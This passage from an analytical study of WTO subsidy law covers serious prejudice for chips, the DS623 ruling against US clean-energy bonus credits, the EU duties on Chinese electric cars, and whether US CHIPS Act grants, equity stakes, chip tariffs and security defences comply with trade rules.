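The closest parallel to Airbus is a chipmaker that could not have entered the market without state money. A complainant could argue that, without the subsidy, the company would have had no chips to sell. The argument is much weaker when a government pays an established chipmaker to build at home. Norland could reply that, without the subsidy, the company would have built the same plant in another country and sold the same chips to the same customers. The other country would have lost an investment, but serious prejudice is about trade in goods, not where factories are built.

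The evidence would also depend on the type of chip. Companies that design their own processors hire a manufacturer under large individual contracts, which a panel could examine much as it examined aircraft orders. Standard memory chips are closer to a commodity, so the complainant would probably have to show an effect on prices across the market. Brazil did this in its case against American cotton subsidies, which the Appellate Body decided in 2005, but the United States was a huge cotton exporter and much of its support rose when prices fell. Memory prices can drop by half within a year because phone makers buy less or because producers have all expanded at once, and a panel would have to separate those effects from the effect of the subsidy.

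Chips change too fast for a case as slow as DS316. Airlines still order versions of the A320, which Airbus launched in 1984, so a ruling on old loans could matter decades later. But a leading chip process may have a successor in two years. If Norland pays its grant in 2026, the plant opens in 2029 and prices fall in 2030, a complaint that moved at the pace of DS316 would lead to retaliation in 2045, about seven chip generations later. Not every case takes that long. The Appellate Body ruled on the American duty on Hynix less than two years after it took effect, though that case did not involve serious prejudice. Advance orders could also help a complainant start early. Airbus lost sales to the 787 years before Boeing delivered the first one, and some chip buyers reserve capacity before a plant is ready.

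The number of subsidising governments may be an even bigger obstacle. The United States and the EU both won their aircraft cases even though both had subsidised, because each panel considered what would have happened without the defendant's subsidies but with the complainant's still in place. That worked in a market with two sellers, where an order lost by one would normally have gone to the other. In memory chips, Norland's company might, without its subsidies, have lost an order to a subsidised producer in a third country instead of to Southmark.

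Price effects raise a similar difficulty. Suppose five governments each pay for plants that add 3 per cent to the world's supply of a memory chip, and each extra 1 per cent of supply lowers the price by about 2 per cent. Together they lower the price by roughly 30 per cent, but a complainant can attribute only about 6 percentage points of that fall to any one government. In countervailing duty cases, Article 15 of the SCM Agreement lets investigators combine the effects of subsidised imports from several countries. The articles on serious prejudice contain no such provision, so each government could argue that its own programme made little difference.

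## Clean technology: the US tax credits and the duties on Chinese electric cars

A complainant can avoid these problems of proof if the subsidy carries a local-content condition, because Article 3 of the SCM Agreement bans such subsidies whatever their effect on trade. Several governments have attached this condition to their clean-energy support, and WTO judges have ruled against them in the main cases.

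The Canadian province of Ontario began offering above-market prices for wind and solar power in 2009, but only to producers that bought a minimum share of their goods and services in Ontario. Japan and the EU complained. Canada replied that the GATT lets governments favour domestic goods in public procurement. *World Trade Organization strikes down climate industrial strategy again* (2026), from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, contrasts this defence with the later American one. The Appellate Body rejected Canada's defence in 2013 because Ontario was buying electricity, while the condition discriminated against foreign turbines and solar panels. It found that the scheme broke the GATT's national treatment rule and the Agreement on Trade-Related Investment Measures (TRIMs Agreement), which bans investment measures that break that rule. But it could not decide whether Ontario's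 prices amounted to a subsidy, because it had no reliable market price to compare them with.

India required some developers in its national solar programme to use Indian-made cells and modules, and the United States complained. In *India*, its 2016 report on the case, the WTO Appellate Body again rejected the procurement defence, along with India's reliance on two of the GATT's general exceptions. India had argued that solar cells were in short supply because it had so few manufacturers. The Appellate Body held that a product is not in short supply if buyers can import enough of it. India then challenged renewable energy schemes in several US states that paid more for locally made equipment, and won before a panel in June 2019. The United States appealed that August, but the Appellate Body stopped functioning before it could hear the case.

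### The American bonus

The US Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *Domestic Content Requirements for Electricity Tax Credits in the IRA* (2025) describes four tax credits for clean electricity that the act created or amended. Two are investment credits, which return part of the cost of building a power plant. The other two are production credits, which pay the owner for each kilowatt-hour the plant generates in its first ten years. A project that uses enough American material earns a bonus, which adds 10 percentage points to an investment credit but only 10 per cent to a production credit, as JD Supra's *Energy Tax Credits For A New World Part V* explains.

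Suppose a developer builds a solar farm for $200 million and qualifies for a 30 per cent investment credit, worth $60 million. The bonus raises the credit to 40 per cent, or $80 million, so the developer can afford almost $20 million extra for American materials. If the developer chooses a production credit of 3 cents a kilowatt-hour instead, the bonus adds only 0.3 cents a kilowatt-hour.

To get the bonus, the project must source all its structural steel and iron from the United States. American products must also make up a minimum share of its manufactured components, such as solar panels and wind turbine blades. According to *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026), that share started at 40 per cent and rises to 55 per cent by 2027 for most projects.

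China filed its complaint, DS623, in March 2024, challenging the bonus and a separate credit for buyers of electric cars. *US slams WTO after losing major clean energy dispute to China* (Kanth, 2026) reports that China did not object to the base credits and told the panel that subsidies for clean energy have a role to play if they do not discriminate. The United States denied the car credit to vehicles with a "foreign entity of concern", such as certain Chinese companies, in their supply chain. USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2025) defended this exclusion under Article XXI, the GATT's security exception. But Congress ended the car credit from 30 September 2025 and China dropped that part of its case three days later, so the panel never ruled on the security defence, which would have been the most useful part of the ruling for governments that subsidise chips.

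The United States did not dispute that the bonus broke the national treatment rule, the TRIMs Agreement and the ban on local-content subsidies. The panel still checked each claim, and *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* (Zhou, 2026) explains its reasoning. The bonus gave developers an incentive to buy American products over foreign ones, which was enough to break the national treatment rule, and the breach of the TRIMs Agreement followed automatically.

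The subsidy claim took more work, because a company can use the credit in three ways:

- It can subtract the credit from its own tax bill. The panel compared it with other taxpayers that invest in or generate electricity but do not qualify, and concluded that the government was giving up revenue.
- Some organisations, particularly those that owe no tax, can treat the credit as tax they have already paid and receive a refund. The panel counted this as a direct transfer of funds or as revenue forgone.
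- A company can sell the credit to another taxpayer for cash. The money comes from a private buyer, but the panel found that, under the law's design, value inevitably passes from the government to the seller.

In all three cases the recipient ends up better off, which is the benefit the SCM Agreement requires for a subsidy to exist. The panel's approach would make it hard for a government to avoid the rules by letting chipmakers sell their tax credits instead of claiming them.

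### Why the public-morals defence failed

The United States based its whole defence on Article XX of the GATT, which lets governments break the agreement's other rules for certain purposes, including protecting public morals, life and health, and exhaustible natural resources. A government relying on the public-morals exception must show that its measure is meant to protect public morals and is necessary to do so. The measure must also satisfy the article's opening clause, which forbids arbitrary discrimination and disguised protectionism.

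The United States argued that China had come to dominate renewable energy through unfair competition, forced labour, theft and coercion, which Americans consider immoral. It said the bonus would protect American morals by reducing reliance on China and winning back market share, and was necessary because everything else had failed. The United States had used a similar argument to defend its tariffs on Chinese goods, but a panel rejected it in September 2020 (*WTO Panel Rules Against U.S. Claim*, 2021).

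China replied that these were economic complaints expressed in moral terms. The EU, a third party to the dispute, agreed that purely economic concerns do not count as public morals.

The panel first had to decide how closely it could examine the American claim. It could have asked only whether the bonus was capable of protecting public morals, but it decided to assess for itself what the bonus was for (Galbraith and Wu, 2026, *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*). It would not be enough that the bonus might happen to serve a moral purpose.

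China accepted that forced labour and theft offend American public morals, so the parties argued about unfair competition and coercion. As evidence, the United States cited the Sherman Act, its main antitrust law, and the Federal Trade Commission Act. The panel agreed that a legal ban can be evidence of what a society considers immoral. But these laws forbid particular business conduct, and the United States had not explained why the same moral rule would cover a government that picks industries to dominate or directs investment into them. Zhou notes that the panel seemed willing to accept a broader rule if a government could show that several of its laws were based on the same values. The United States also had not made clear what the supposed moral rule against coercion covered.

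The panel also looked at how the United States had justified the measures at the time. Neither the act nor its implementing rules mention public morals. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and several senators had promoted the measures as a way to strengthen energy security, supply chains and domestic manufacturing, and none of them had presented the bonus as a moral measure.

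Its design did not fit a moral purpose either. A developer that builds entirely with Chinese steel still gets the base credit, $60 million of a possible $80 million in the solar farm example. Even at the highest threshold, 45 per cent of the components may come from China. A developer that uses Canadian or Japanese steel also loses the bonus, though the United States does not accuse those countries of forced labour or theft. The panel concluded that the steel requirement "does not, and cannot, express any kind of moral disapprobation".

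Naidu seems to go too far in inferring that a government undermines its moral case whenever it uses a financial incentive instead of a ban. A government could express a moral judgement by paying a bonus for panels certified as free of forced labour, wherever they were made. The harder problem for future defendants is that a local-content condition disqualifies goods from friendly countries as well as those from the country accused of misconduct.

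Because the defence failed at this first step, the panel did not consider whether the bonus was necessary or whether it met the requirements of the opening clause.

### American chip and AI policy as evidence

China also cited American industrial policy as evidence against the United States. It submitted executive orders aimed at "dominance" in energy and artificial intelligence, and pointed to the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which is meant to restore American leadership in semiconductors. It also cited fossil fuel subsidies and quotas for the sale of renewable fuel. Naidu reports that the panel took this material as a reason to doubt that Americans share a single moral rule against everything one might call non-market.

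The panel had asked the United States what it meant by "non-market". The United States replied, in an answer reprinted in the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Questions and Responses in DS623 on Non-Market Policies* (2025), that the term can cover any policy that displaces the results of fair competition. It gave as examples targets for dominating an industry, state-directed investment and capacity beyond what a market would support. It also cited an estimated $50 billion that China put into solar factories between 2000 and 2010. The blog asks in what sense the United States isn't also seeking to dominate particular industries globally through its own subsidies and tariffs, and doubts that a rule based on that aim would be easy to enforce.

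Galbraith and Wu read the panel as saying that a government's moral objection is credible only if the government acts consistently with it. The finding is narrower. The panel was deciding whether Americans morally object to state intervention in markets in general, and their government's own interventions were obvious evidence that they do not. It did not rule that American support for chips or AI breaks WTO rules. But a government that publicly aims for dominance in AI will now find it harder to defend its trade measures by arguing that the same aim is immoral in other countries.

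### Do the general exceptions cover subsidies at all?

Even a good defence under Article XX might not have saved the bonus. The article provides that nothing in "this Agreement", meaning the GATT, prevents a government from taking the listed measures. The TRIMs Agreement has a clause that adopts the GATT's exceptions, but the SCM Agreement has none. A government could therefore justify breaking the national treatment rule and still have to withdraw the subsidy.

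The United States argued that Article XX does apply to the SCM Agreement, as the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The U.S. Argument that GATT Article XX Applies to Non-GATT Goods Agreements* (2025) reported while the case was under way. USTR's *United States Second Written Submission* (2025) based this argument on provisions that link the SCM Agreement to the GATT and on the negotiating history. When the panel asked both sides about that history, the United States answered that the negotiators of the late 1980s and early 1990s had set out to develop the GATT's existing subsidy rules, to which the exceptions already applied. It said the negotiators had listed problems to fix and the exceptions were not among them.

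Silence is weak evidence, though, since the negotiators may not have thought about the question. The strongest text the United States cited in that answer, Article 32.1 and its footnote, concerns a government acting against another country's subsidy, not defending its own. The negotiators would also have had less need for Article 8's temporary list of protected subsidies if they had thought Article XX already protected subsidies with a good purpose.

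On the other hand, it would be odd if a government could ban an import to protect health but could not use a subsidy, which is milder, for the same purpose. The blogger finds the American position more persuasive than most people do, and would like to hear from the negotiators what they intended.

Whether Article XX applies to subsidies did not affect the result in DS623, because the public-morals defence failed either way. The question matters for chips because the security exception in Article XXI also refers to "this Agreement". A government defending a chip subsidy on security grounds would first have to show that the exception covers the SCM Agreement.

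### A ruling the United States could block

The panel issued its report on 30 January 2026 and recommended that the United States withdraw the bonus by 1 October, a date it called "a reasonable deadline", according to Reuters' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies* (2026). The case took 22 months from complaint to ruling. The official limit for a panel on a prohibited subsidy is 90 days, but the first panel report on Airbus took more than five years.

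On 23 February, the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which is unable to hear appeals, and it notified other WTO members at a meeting the next day. The appeal stopped members from adopting the report, so the October deadline never became binding and China could not ask for permission to retaliate. At the same meeting, members agreed to China's request for a panel on Indian measures that support batteries and electric vehicles, according to SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026).

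The Trump administration had already cancelled the car credit in 2025 but not the bonus, although the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives writes that it had cancelled the offending measures. Congress also restricted the underlying credits that year. Wind and solar projects that start construction after 4 July 2026 must be in service by the end of 2027 to qualify, so fewer of them will be able to claim any bonus. American politics has therefore done more to shrink this subsidy than the WTO ruling has.

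MOFCOM (2026), China's commerce ministry, welcomed the panel's ruling as objective and impartial and called on the United States to correct its practices. USTR (2026) complained that the panel had faulted the United States for defending industries that China had targeted, but had not mentioned the harm from China's own policies and excess capacity. USTR also called it absurd to question whether Americans care about fair competition.

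USTR's complaint about the panel's silence is a little unfair, because the panel had to rule on the American measures that China had challenged. The United States could have brought its own case against Chinese subsidies. Its frustration has some basis, though, because China could win by pointing to the text of the act, while the United States would probably have had to prove serious prejudice, which was difficult in the aircraft cases. The rules are much tougher on a modest bonus with a local-content condition than on far larger support without one.

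Climate campaigners objected for other reasons. Public Citizen's *WTO Ruling Against Biden-Era Clean Energy Policies Undermines Climate Action* argues that the rules hinder the industrial policies needed for a fast move to clean energy. A government can still subsidise clean energy if it lets developers buy their equipment anywhere, but voters and legislators may only support the spending if it creates jobs at home.

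The Roosevelt Institute's *The World Trade Organization Rules Against Biden's Clean Energy Law* (2026) also blames the American lawyers. It argues that they could have defended the bonus as a way to protect life or conserve natural resources, or as a response to a domestic shortage, and suggests that the Trump administration may not have wanted to defend Biden's climate policy. These defences would have been more natural than public morals, but probably not much stronger. The shortage argument failed for India in 2016. To make an environmental defence, the lawyers would have had to explain how a solar farm built with American steel cuts emissions more than one built with cheaper imported steel, when the savings could pay for more panels. The best answer is that the world needs more than one reliable supplier of solar equipment, but that does not explain why a project should lose the bonus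 for using Canadian steel.

Naidu, who works at the South Centre, a research body for developing countries, says the United States runs a prohibited subsidy regime worth hundreds of billions of dollars and faces no pressure to comply. The lack of pressure is real, but the figure is misleading because estimates of that size, such as the Congressional Budget Office's $825 billion over ten years, cover all of the act's clean energy tax provisions. The panel ruled against only the bonus, which is a quarter of the credit in the solar farm example. Naidu's more general point, that a poor country could not afford subsidies on this scale or ignore a ruling against them so easily, is more convincing.

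Future defendants will probably try the security exception instead. Galbraith and Wu expect it to suit arguments about strategic rivalry better, because panels give governments more leeway under it. Governments could also drop the local-content condition, since most chip programmes can achieve much of their purpose by requiring only that the factory be in the country.

### The EU's duties on Chinese electric cars

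The EU wanted to counter Chinese subsidies for electric cars. It could use a countervailing duty because the cars were already being sold in Europe.

The European Commission opened its investigation on 4 October 2023 on its own initiative, which the SCM Agreement allows in special circumstances. Normally an industry applies for an investigation. Several European carmakers opposed the case. The German manufacturers in particular sold many cars in China and feared retaliation, and some companies imported their own cars from Chinese factories.

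Chinese-made cars' share of the EU's electric car market rose from about 4 per cent in 2020 to 25 per cent in the year to September 2023. These cars included Western brands such as Tesla, which exports from its Shanghai plant. The Commission examined three Chinese groups, BYD, Geely and SAIC, in detail. It found that they had received grants, tax breaks, cheap loans and land, and batteries and other inputs for less than they were worth. The question with the batteries, as with the Korean banks' loans to Hynix, was whether the government was behind the suppliers' generous terms.

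The Commission found that the imports threatened to injure European producers, not that they had already done so. The SCM Agreement accepts either finding as a basis for duties. When a case rests on a threat alone, the final duty generally applies only from the date of the final decision, so the Commission did not collect the provisional duties it had set in July 2024.

The final duties took effect on 30 October 2024, just under 13 months after the investigation began. They come on top of the EU's ordinary 10 per cent tariff on cars.

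| Producer | Countervailing duty | Total with the ordinary tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla (Shanghai) | 7.8 per cent | 17.8 per cent |
| BYD | 17.0 per cent | 27.0 per cent |
| Geely | 18.8 per cent | 28.8 per cent |
| Other companies that cooperated | 20.7 per cent | 30.7 per cent |
| SAIC, and companies that did not cooperate | 35.3 per cent | 45.3 per cent |

The EU's countervailing duty on a car with a declared value of €20,000 is €3,400 if BYD made it and €7,060 if SAIC did. The rates differ because of how much support the Commission attributed to each company and how fully each answered its questions. If a company withholds information, investigators may use other available facts instead, which usually produces a higher rate. This gives them an advantage over a WTO complainant, which cannot set a duty on the basis of missing evidence and may never see the subsidised company's accounts.

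The duties were unpopular within the EU as well. In October 2024, ten member states voted for them, twelve abstained and five, including Germany, voted against. The duties could still go ahead because only a qualified majority against them would have blocked them.

China challenged the provisional duties at the WTO in August 2024 and the final ones that November. The second complaint, DS630, went to a panel in April 2025. China also opened investigations into European brandy, pork and dairy products, and later imposed duties on all three. The dispute about cars thus also hurt European farmers and distillers, as the aircraft disputes had hurt cheese producers.

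The two sides have also negotiated about price undertakings. Under Article 18 of the SCM Agreement, an exporter can avoid a countervailing duty by promising to raise its prices enough to remove the subsidy or the injury. Suppose a carmaker charges European importers €20,000 for a car that is subject to a €4,000 duty. If it agrees to a minimum price of €24,000 instead, the buyer pays about the same, but the extra €4,000 goes to the carmaker rather than to EU customs. Exporters therefore tend to prefer undertakings if they can still sell enough cars at the higher price.

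The Commission turned down the Chinese industry's minimum-price offers in 2024. A minimum price is hard to enforce for cars, which come in many versions, and a company could evade it by giving the same importer a discount on its hybrids. In February 2026 the Commission accepted an offer from Volkswagen for the Cupra Tavascan, an electric car made in Anhui, China. Volkswagen agreed to a minimum price, a limit on the number of imports and investments in the EU. The deal covers one model from a European company, so it is only modest evidence that such agreements could replace the duties on the big Chinese brands.

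### What a duty can and cannot do

China is the complainant in both DS623, which concerns US tax credits, and DS630, which concerns EU duties meant to offset subsidies for Chinese electric cars. Both measures have stayed in place while the cases go on. An importing country can impose such duties on its own authority, so the EU did not need WTO approval before it started charging them. An exporting country that disagrees has to bring a case and wait for the ruling.

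DS630 could still lead to a binding result, because China and the EU both take part in the interim appeal arrangement. But a ruling against the EU might not end the duties. The Commission could correct its calculations and keep the duties at a lower rate, as it did after Korea's case over Hynix. WTO rulings also do not normally require a government to refund duties already collected. The duties on electric cars run until late October 2029 unless the EU changes or extends them.

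However, the duties apply only to battery-electric cars that enter the EU from China. Chinese manufacturers can avoid them by exporting plug-in hybrids, which the investigation did not cover, or by building cars in Europe, as BYD planned to do in Hungary even before the duties took effect. The duties also do not help European companies that are losing sales to subsidised rivals in the Chinese market or in third countries such as Brazil and Thailand.

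These limits would be tighter for chips. Most chips reach consumers inside phones, computers and cars, and a duty on memory chips would not apply to a memory chip inside an imported phone. Investigators could define the product more broadly, but then they would have to show injury to domestic producers of phones. A country with no chip producers could not impose a duty, because it would have no domestic industry that the imports could injure. Where there is such an industry, a duty raises costs for every domestic company that buys chips, including those that build data centres, so a government that wants cheap computing power has a reason not to impose one.

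## The US CHIPS Act: grants, tax credits and government shareholdings

President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act on 9 August 2022, a week before he signed the Inflation Reduction Act. China challenged the later act's clean-energy credits at the WTO and won, but no government has brought a case there against the American chip subsidies.

### The programme in late 2026

The act provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion for plants and equipment in the United States and $11 billion for research. Kim's *Chip Security* explains that a grant normally covers 5 to 15 per cent of a project's cost, and that grants, loans and loan guarantees together may cover no more than 35 per cent. In late 2024 the Commerce Department awarded $7.9 billion to Intel, $6.6 billion to Taiwan's TSMC and $4.7 billion to South Korea's Samsung, according to Lee's *Revival of Industrial Policy*.

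Any company that meets the conditions can also claim a tax credit for part of the cost of a plant that makes chips or chipmaking machinery, and there is no limit on the total cost to the government. The credit was 25 per cent in the 2022 act, and Congress raised it to 35 per cent in July 2025 for plants that enter service from 2026. As passed, the 2022 act restricts the credit to projects that start construction by the end of 2026.

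A company that takes a grant must agree not to expand its chipmaking significantly in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years. The Commerce Department generally treats expanding an existing plant's capacity by more than 5 per cent as a breach, though the limit is looser for older types of chip. The department can recover the whole grant if the company breaks this limit or shares sensitive technology with an entity under Chinese control.

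The Trump administration has started to take shares in companies in return for grants. In August 2025 it released $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won and received about 10 per cent of the company. According to court documents described in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". In the board's minutes, the proposed terms were described as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later.

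Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued the company's board and the Commerce Department in a Delaware federal court on 10 April 2026. Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026) lists the case as a challenge to a government agency's decision. Paisner alleges that the board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate, and won the immediate release of the grants. The court is due to hear the case on 10 December. Taylor-Kale (2026), a former Pentagon official for industrial policy, welcomes the lawsuit in *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, and says the administration has made about 30 deals with companies and has stretched federal law to justify taking ownership.

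The administration has continued this approach. In letters of July 2026, it offered seven companies a total of $874 million in return for equity. It does not seem to ask for shares every time. In October it signed letters of intent for up to $389 million in research awards to four companies, two of which are developing fusion power. Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026) mentions no shares in return.

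### Are the grants and credits subsidies?

The grants, loans and tax credit easily meet the SCM Agreement's first tests for a subsidy. Lee classifies the tax credit much as the DS623 panel classified the clean-energy credits. All three kinds of support are specific because the law reserves them for the chip industry. The research awards can also be challenged, since research aid no longer has special protection. Qureshi (2024), in *The U.S. CHIPS and Science Act of 2022*, compares them to the research money and tax breaks that Boeing received.

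Lee and Qureshi disagree about whether any of the support is prohibited. Lee thinks not, because the money goes to manufacturers and does not depend on exports or on the use of American inputs. Qureshi suggests several reasons it might be. The act aims to make American chipmakers more competitive globally, so some of the subsidised chips will be exported. It pays for plants in the United States, which Qureshi sees as a sign of local sourcing. Its limit on expansion in China could also count as a kind of reverse export condition, since a plant in China might otherwise have exported chips.

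Lee's argument is more persuasive. A subsidy is not prohibited merely because it requires domestic production or because exports are expected. A company can comply with the limit on expansion in China without exporting any chips from the United States. Qureshi raises these points as questions for further study rather than firm conclusions.

A more promising target for a complaint is the Commerce Department's 2023 call for applications, which counted a commitment to use American iron, steel and construction materials in an applicant's favour. The SCM Agreement prohibits subsidies conditional on using domestic goods, even if that is only one of several conditions. But this preference is not necessarily a condition, because a company could win a grant without making the commitment. A complainant would need to show that an award contract required the company to buy American materials.

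### What happens when the government takes shares

Under the private-investor test, swapping a grant for shares can reduce the benefit or even remove it.

The government received its shares at $20.47 each, when they were trading at about $24.80. That week the Japanese investor SoftBank had agreed to buy $2 billion of new Intel shares at $23, and in September the chip designer Nvidia agreed to buy $5 billion at $23.28. Both private investors agreed to pay more per share than the government did, though neither bought as much. On this evidence, the deal turned $8.9 billion of pure subsidy into a share purchase with little or no benefit to Intel.

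A complainant could reply that the $2.2 billion in grants the government had already paid Intel should also count. The total would then be $11.1 billion, still close to the roughly $11 billion at which President Trump valued the shares. The panel in Korea's case against the EU's duty on Hynix supports this reasoning, since it refused to treat a debt-for-equity swap as a grant when the owners had given up part of the company.

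The pressure on Intel does not help the complainant much either. It shows that the government was not behaving like an ordinary investor, but the test is whether Intel got better terms than the market would have offered. Intel's reluctance to sell is some evidence that it did not.

The Commerce Department's lawyer also told Intel to weigh the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. Such goodwill could be worth a lot, but it isn't on the SCM Agreement's list of financial contributions. If officials pushed other companies to buy from Intel, a complainant could argue that the government had directed private bodies to support it, as in the Hynix cases.

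If the court hearing the lawsuit cancelled the share transfer but let Intel keep the money, the $8.9 billion would become a plain grant again and its full value would count as a benefit.

The same reasoning is harder to apply to an unlisted company, because there may be no recent price paid by private investors for comparison.

### Adding up the support for one plant

Suppose a company builds a chip plant in the United States for $20 billion, and $18 billion of that qualifies for the tax credit. The numbers below are invented but fit the programme's limits, and they ignore inflation and any tax due on the grant.

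| Support | Terms | Benefit over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Federal grant | 10 per cent of the plant's cost | $2.0 billion |
| Investment tax credit | 35 per cent of $18 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Federal loan | $3 billion for ten years, at 2 percentage points below the market rate | $0.6 billion |
| State and local tax relief | $50 million a year | $0.5 billion |
| Total | | $9.4 billion |

The subsidy covers 47 per cent of the plant's cost. The tax credit makes up two-thirds of the subsidy, although the grants attract more attention. The credit would have been worth $4.5 billion at the old rate of 25 per cent, and the 2025 rate increase added nearly as much as the federal grant. If the government took shares worth $2 billion in return for the grant, the total benefit would fall to $7.4 billion.

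Suppose the plant sells $6 billion of chips a year. If an importing country spread the $9.4 billion over ten years, it could calculate a subsidy of $940 million a year, or 15.7 per cent of sales. Its countervailing duty could not exceed that rate.

Serious prejudice would be much harder to prove. Lee argues the subsidies are likely to cause harm because Samsung and TSMC would probably not have built their American plants without them, since production in the United States can cost up to 40 per cent more. Chips from these plants may displace imports in the United States and compete with other countries' chips elsewhere.

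However, the high costs also help the American defence. If the chips would cost $4 billion a year to make abroad and 20 per cent more in the United States, the extra cost is $800 million a year, which uses up most of the $940 million subsidy. The company is then only $140 million a year, or 2.3 per cent of its sales, better off than if it had built the same plant abroad without a subsidy. That supports the argument that, without the subsidy, it would have made the same chips abroad and sold them at nearly the same price.

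Lee also suggests that some awards may be large enough to trigger Article 6.1's presumption of serious prejudice, but that presumption has lapsed.

### Do the subsidies discriminate?

Kim argues instead that the act violates the GATT's two main rules against discrimination. The most-favoured-nation rule in Article I requires a government to give similar goods from all WTO members the same advantages. The clean-energy bonus broke the other rule, national treatment, which is in Article III. If either claim succeeded, a complainant could avoid proving serious prejudice.

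The national treatment claim faces an obstacle in Article III:8(b), which exempts subsidies paid only to domestic producers. Kim does not mention this exemption when discussing the two rules. TSMC's Arizona subsidiary is a domestic producer for this purpose because it makes its chips in the United States.

The tax credit is slightly more open to challenge. In a 2018 ruling on Brazilian tax breaks, the Appellate Body held that Article III:8(b) covers subsidies that a government pays out, but not lower taxes on domestic products. The United States could answer that its credit reduces a company's income tax, not a tax on chips, and that companies can take it in cash.

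Kim considers the most-favoured-nation claim stronger. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix can receive grants, but Chinese-controlled companies cannot. One reply is that Article I protects goods, not companies. A grant for a plant in Arizona gives chips imported from Taiwan no advantage over chips imported from China.

Kim anticipates this reply and cites a ruling from 2000, in which the Appellate Body struck down a Canadian tariff exemption that was open only to certain car manufacturers. Canada, too, had argued that its conditions applied to companies and not to the cars' origin. But the Canadian exemption applied to imported cars, so it gave some countries' goods an advantage over others, which the American grants do not do.

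A 2005 panel ruling on shipbuilding is a closer parallel. The EU had allowed subsidies for European shipyards that were competing with Korean ones, and Korea complained that this discriminated against it. The panel held that subsidies permitted by Article III:8(b) also fall outside the most-favoured-nation rule. Later panels do not have to follow that ruling, but it rejected almost exactly the argument that Kim makes. At least for the grants, a complainant would probably have to rely on the SCM Agreement instead and prove harm.

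### Chip tariffs that spare companies investing in America

Kim's argument works much better against the administration's newer plan to tax imported chips but exempt companies that build in the United States. In January 2026 the president imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets him restrict imports that threaten national security. So far the tariff has had little effect on AI. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of the year almost untaxed, because the tariff does not apply to imports for American data centres. A review that could end this exemption was due on 1 July, but the administration had not published it by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and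 does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026).

The White House also said in January that it might follow this with a broader tariff and reduce it for companies that invest in American chip production. On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the administration was working on the tariff and that companies producing in the United States would not pay it, as The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) reports. He did not announce a rate or a start date.

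A trade deal with Taiwan that January had already set out how such an exemption could work. While a Taiwanese company is building a plant in the United States, it may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of the Section 232 tariff. Once the plant is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity. In July TSMC added $100 billion to its planned American investment, bringing the total to $265 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the deal for the increase. TSMC's customers also want far more AI chips than it can make, so it might have made some of the investment without the deal.

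An exemption like this can be worth more than all the subsidies for a plant. A company that imports $10 billion of chips a year would save $2.5 billion a year if it were exempt from a 25 per cent tariff, while the support in the table above is worth $940 million a year. The exemption also does not reduce the revenue the government was already collecting, so Congress does not need to approve any spending.

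It is much easier to challenge, however. The United States promised in the 1990s not to charge tariffs on most chips, so the tariff itself breaks a GATT commitment. The exemption resembles the Canadian one because it favors imports from companies that manufacture in the country granting it, and few Chinese chipmakers could qualify. It may also be a subsidy, since the Appellate Body treated Canada's uncollected tariffs as revenue forgone. The Appellate Body also found that the Canadian scheme was a prohibited export subsidy, because manufacturers that exported more cars could import more of them duty-free. The Taiwanese formula depends on American capacity, not exports, so it may escape that finding. But the United States would still have to defend the tariff, almost certainly on security grounds.

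### The security exception

Article XXI of the GATT says that nothing in the agreement prevents a member from taking "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action:

- relates to nuclear materials;
- relates to trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment; or
- is taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

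The United States argues that the words "which it considers" apply to this whole passage, including the list. On that reading, each government decides for itself whether there is an emergency, and a panel cannot review that decision. When China complained about American export controls on chips in December 2022, the United States replied that security issues are "political matters not susceptible to review".

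In 2019, a WTO panel ruled for the first time on whether panels can review a government's security claim. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting goods that crossed its territory on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that the panel could not review its security claim, and the United States supported it as a third party. The panel held that a government decides what is necessary for its security, but a panel must check whether the action fits one of the situations listed in the exception. Otherwise the exception would be "an incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny".

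The panel described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic differences qualify only if they also affect defence, military or public-order interests. A government can largely define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and the measure must be plausibly linked to those interests. Russia won under this test because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency.

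Later panels also insisted on deciding whether there was an emergency, and the United States lost twice:

| Dispute | Claimed emergency | Panel's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Russian transit restrictions (2019) | Conflict with Ukraine | Accepted the defence |
| Saudi treatment of Qatari intellectual property (2020) | Saudi Arabia's break in relations with Qatar | Accepted the emergency, but found no plausible link to the failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster |
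| US steel and aluminium tariffs (2022) | Excess capacity in the world's metal industries | Rejected the defence |
| US rule that Hong Kong goods be labelled as Chinese (2022) | Repression in Hong Kong | Rejected the defence |

The steel panel said that an emergency must be at least comparable to war in its effect on international relations. The Hong Kong panel required a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations. The United States appealed both rulings in January 2023, so neither is binding.

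Kim concludes that the CHIPS Act would fail this test, because the United States and China are not at war and still have trade and diplomatic relations. The steel case is an especially bad precedent for the United States because it also involved a strategic industry and fears about dependence on imports. The two countries' tariff truce of autumn 2025 makes it even harder to claim that relations have nearly broken down.

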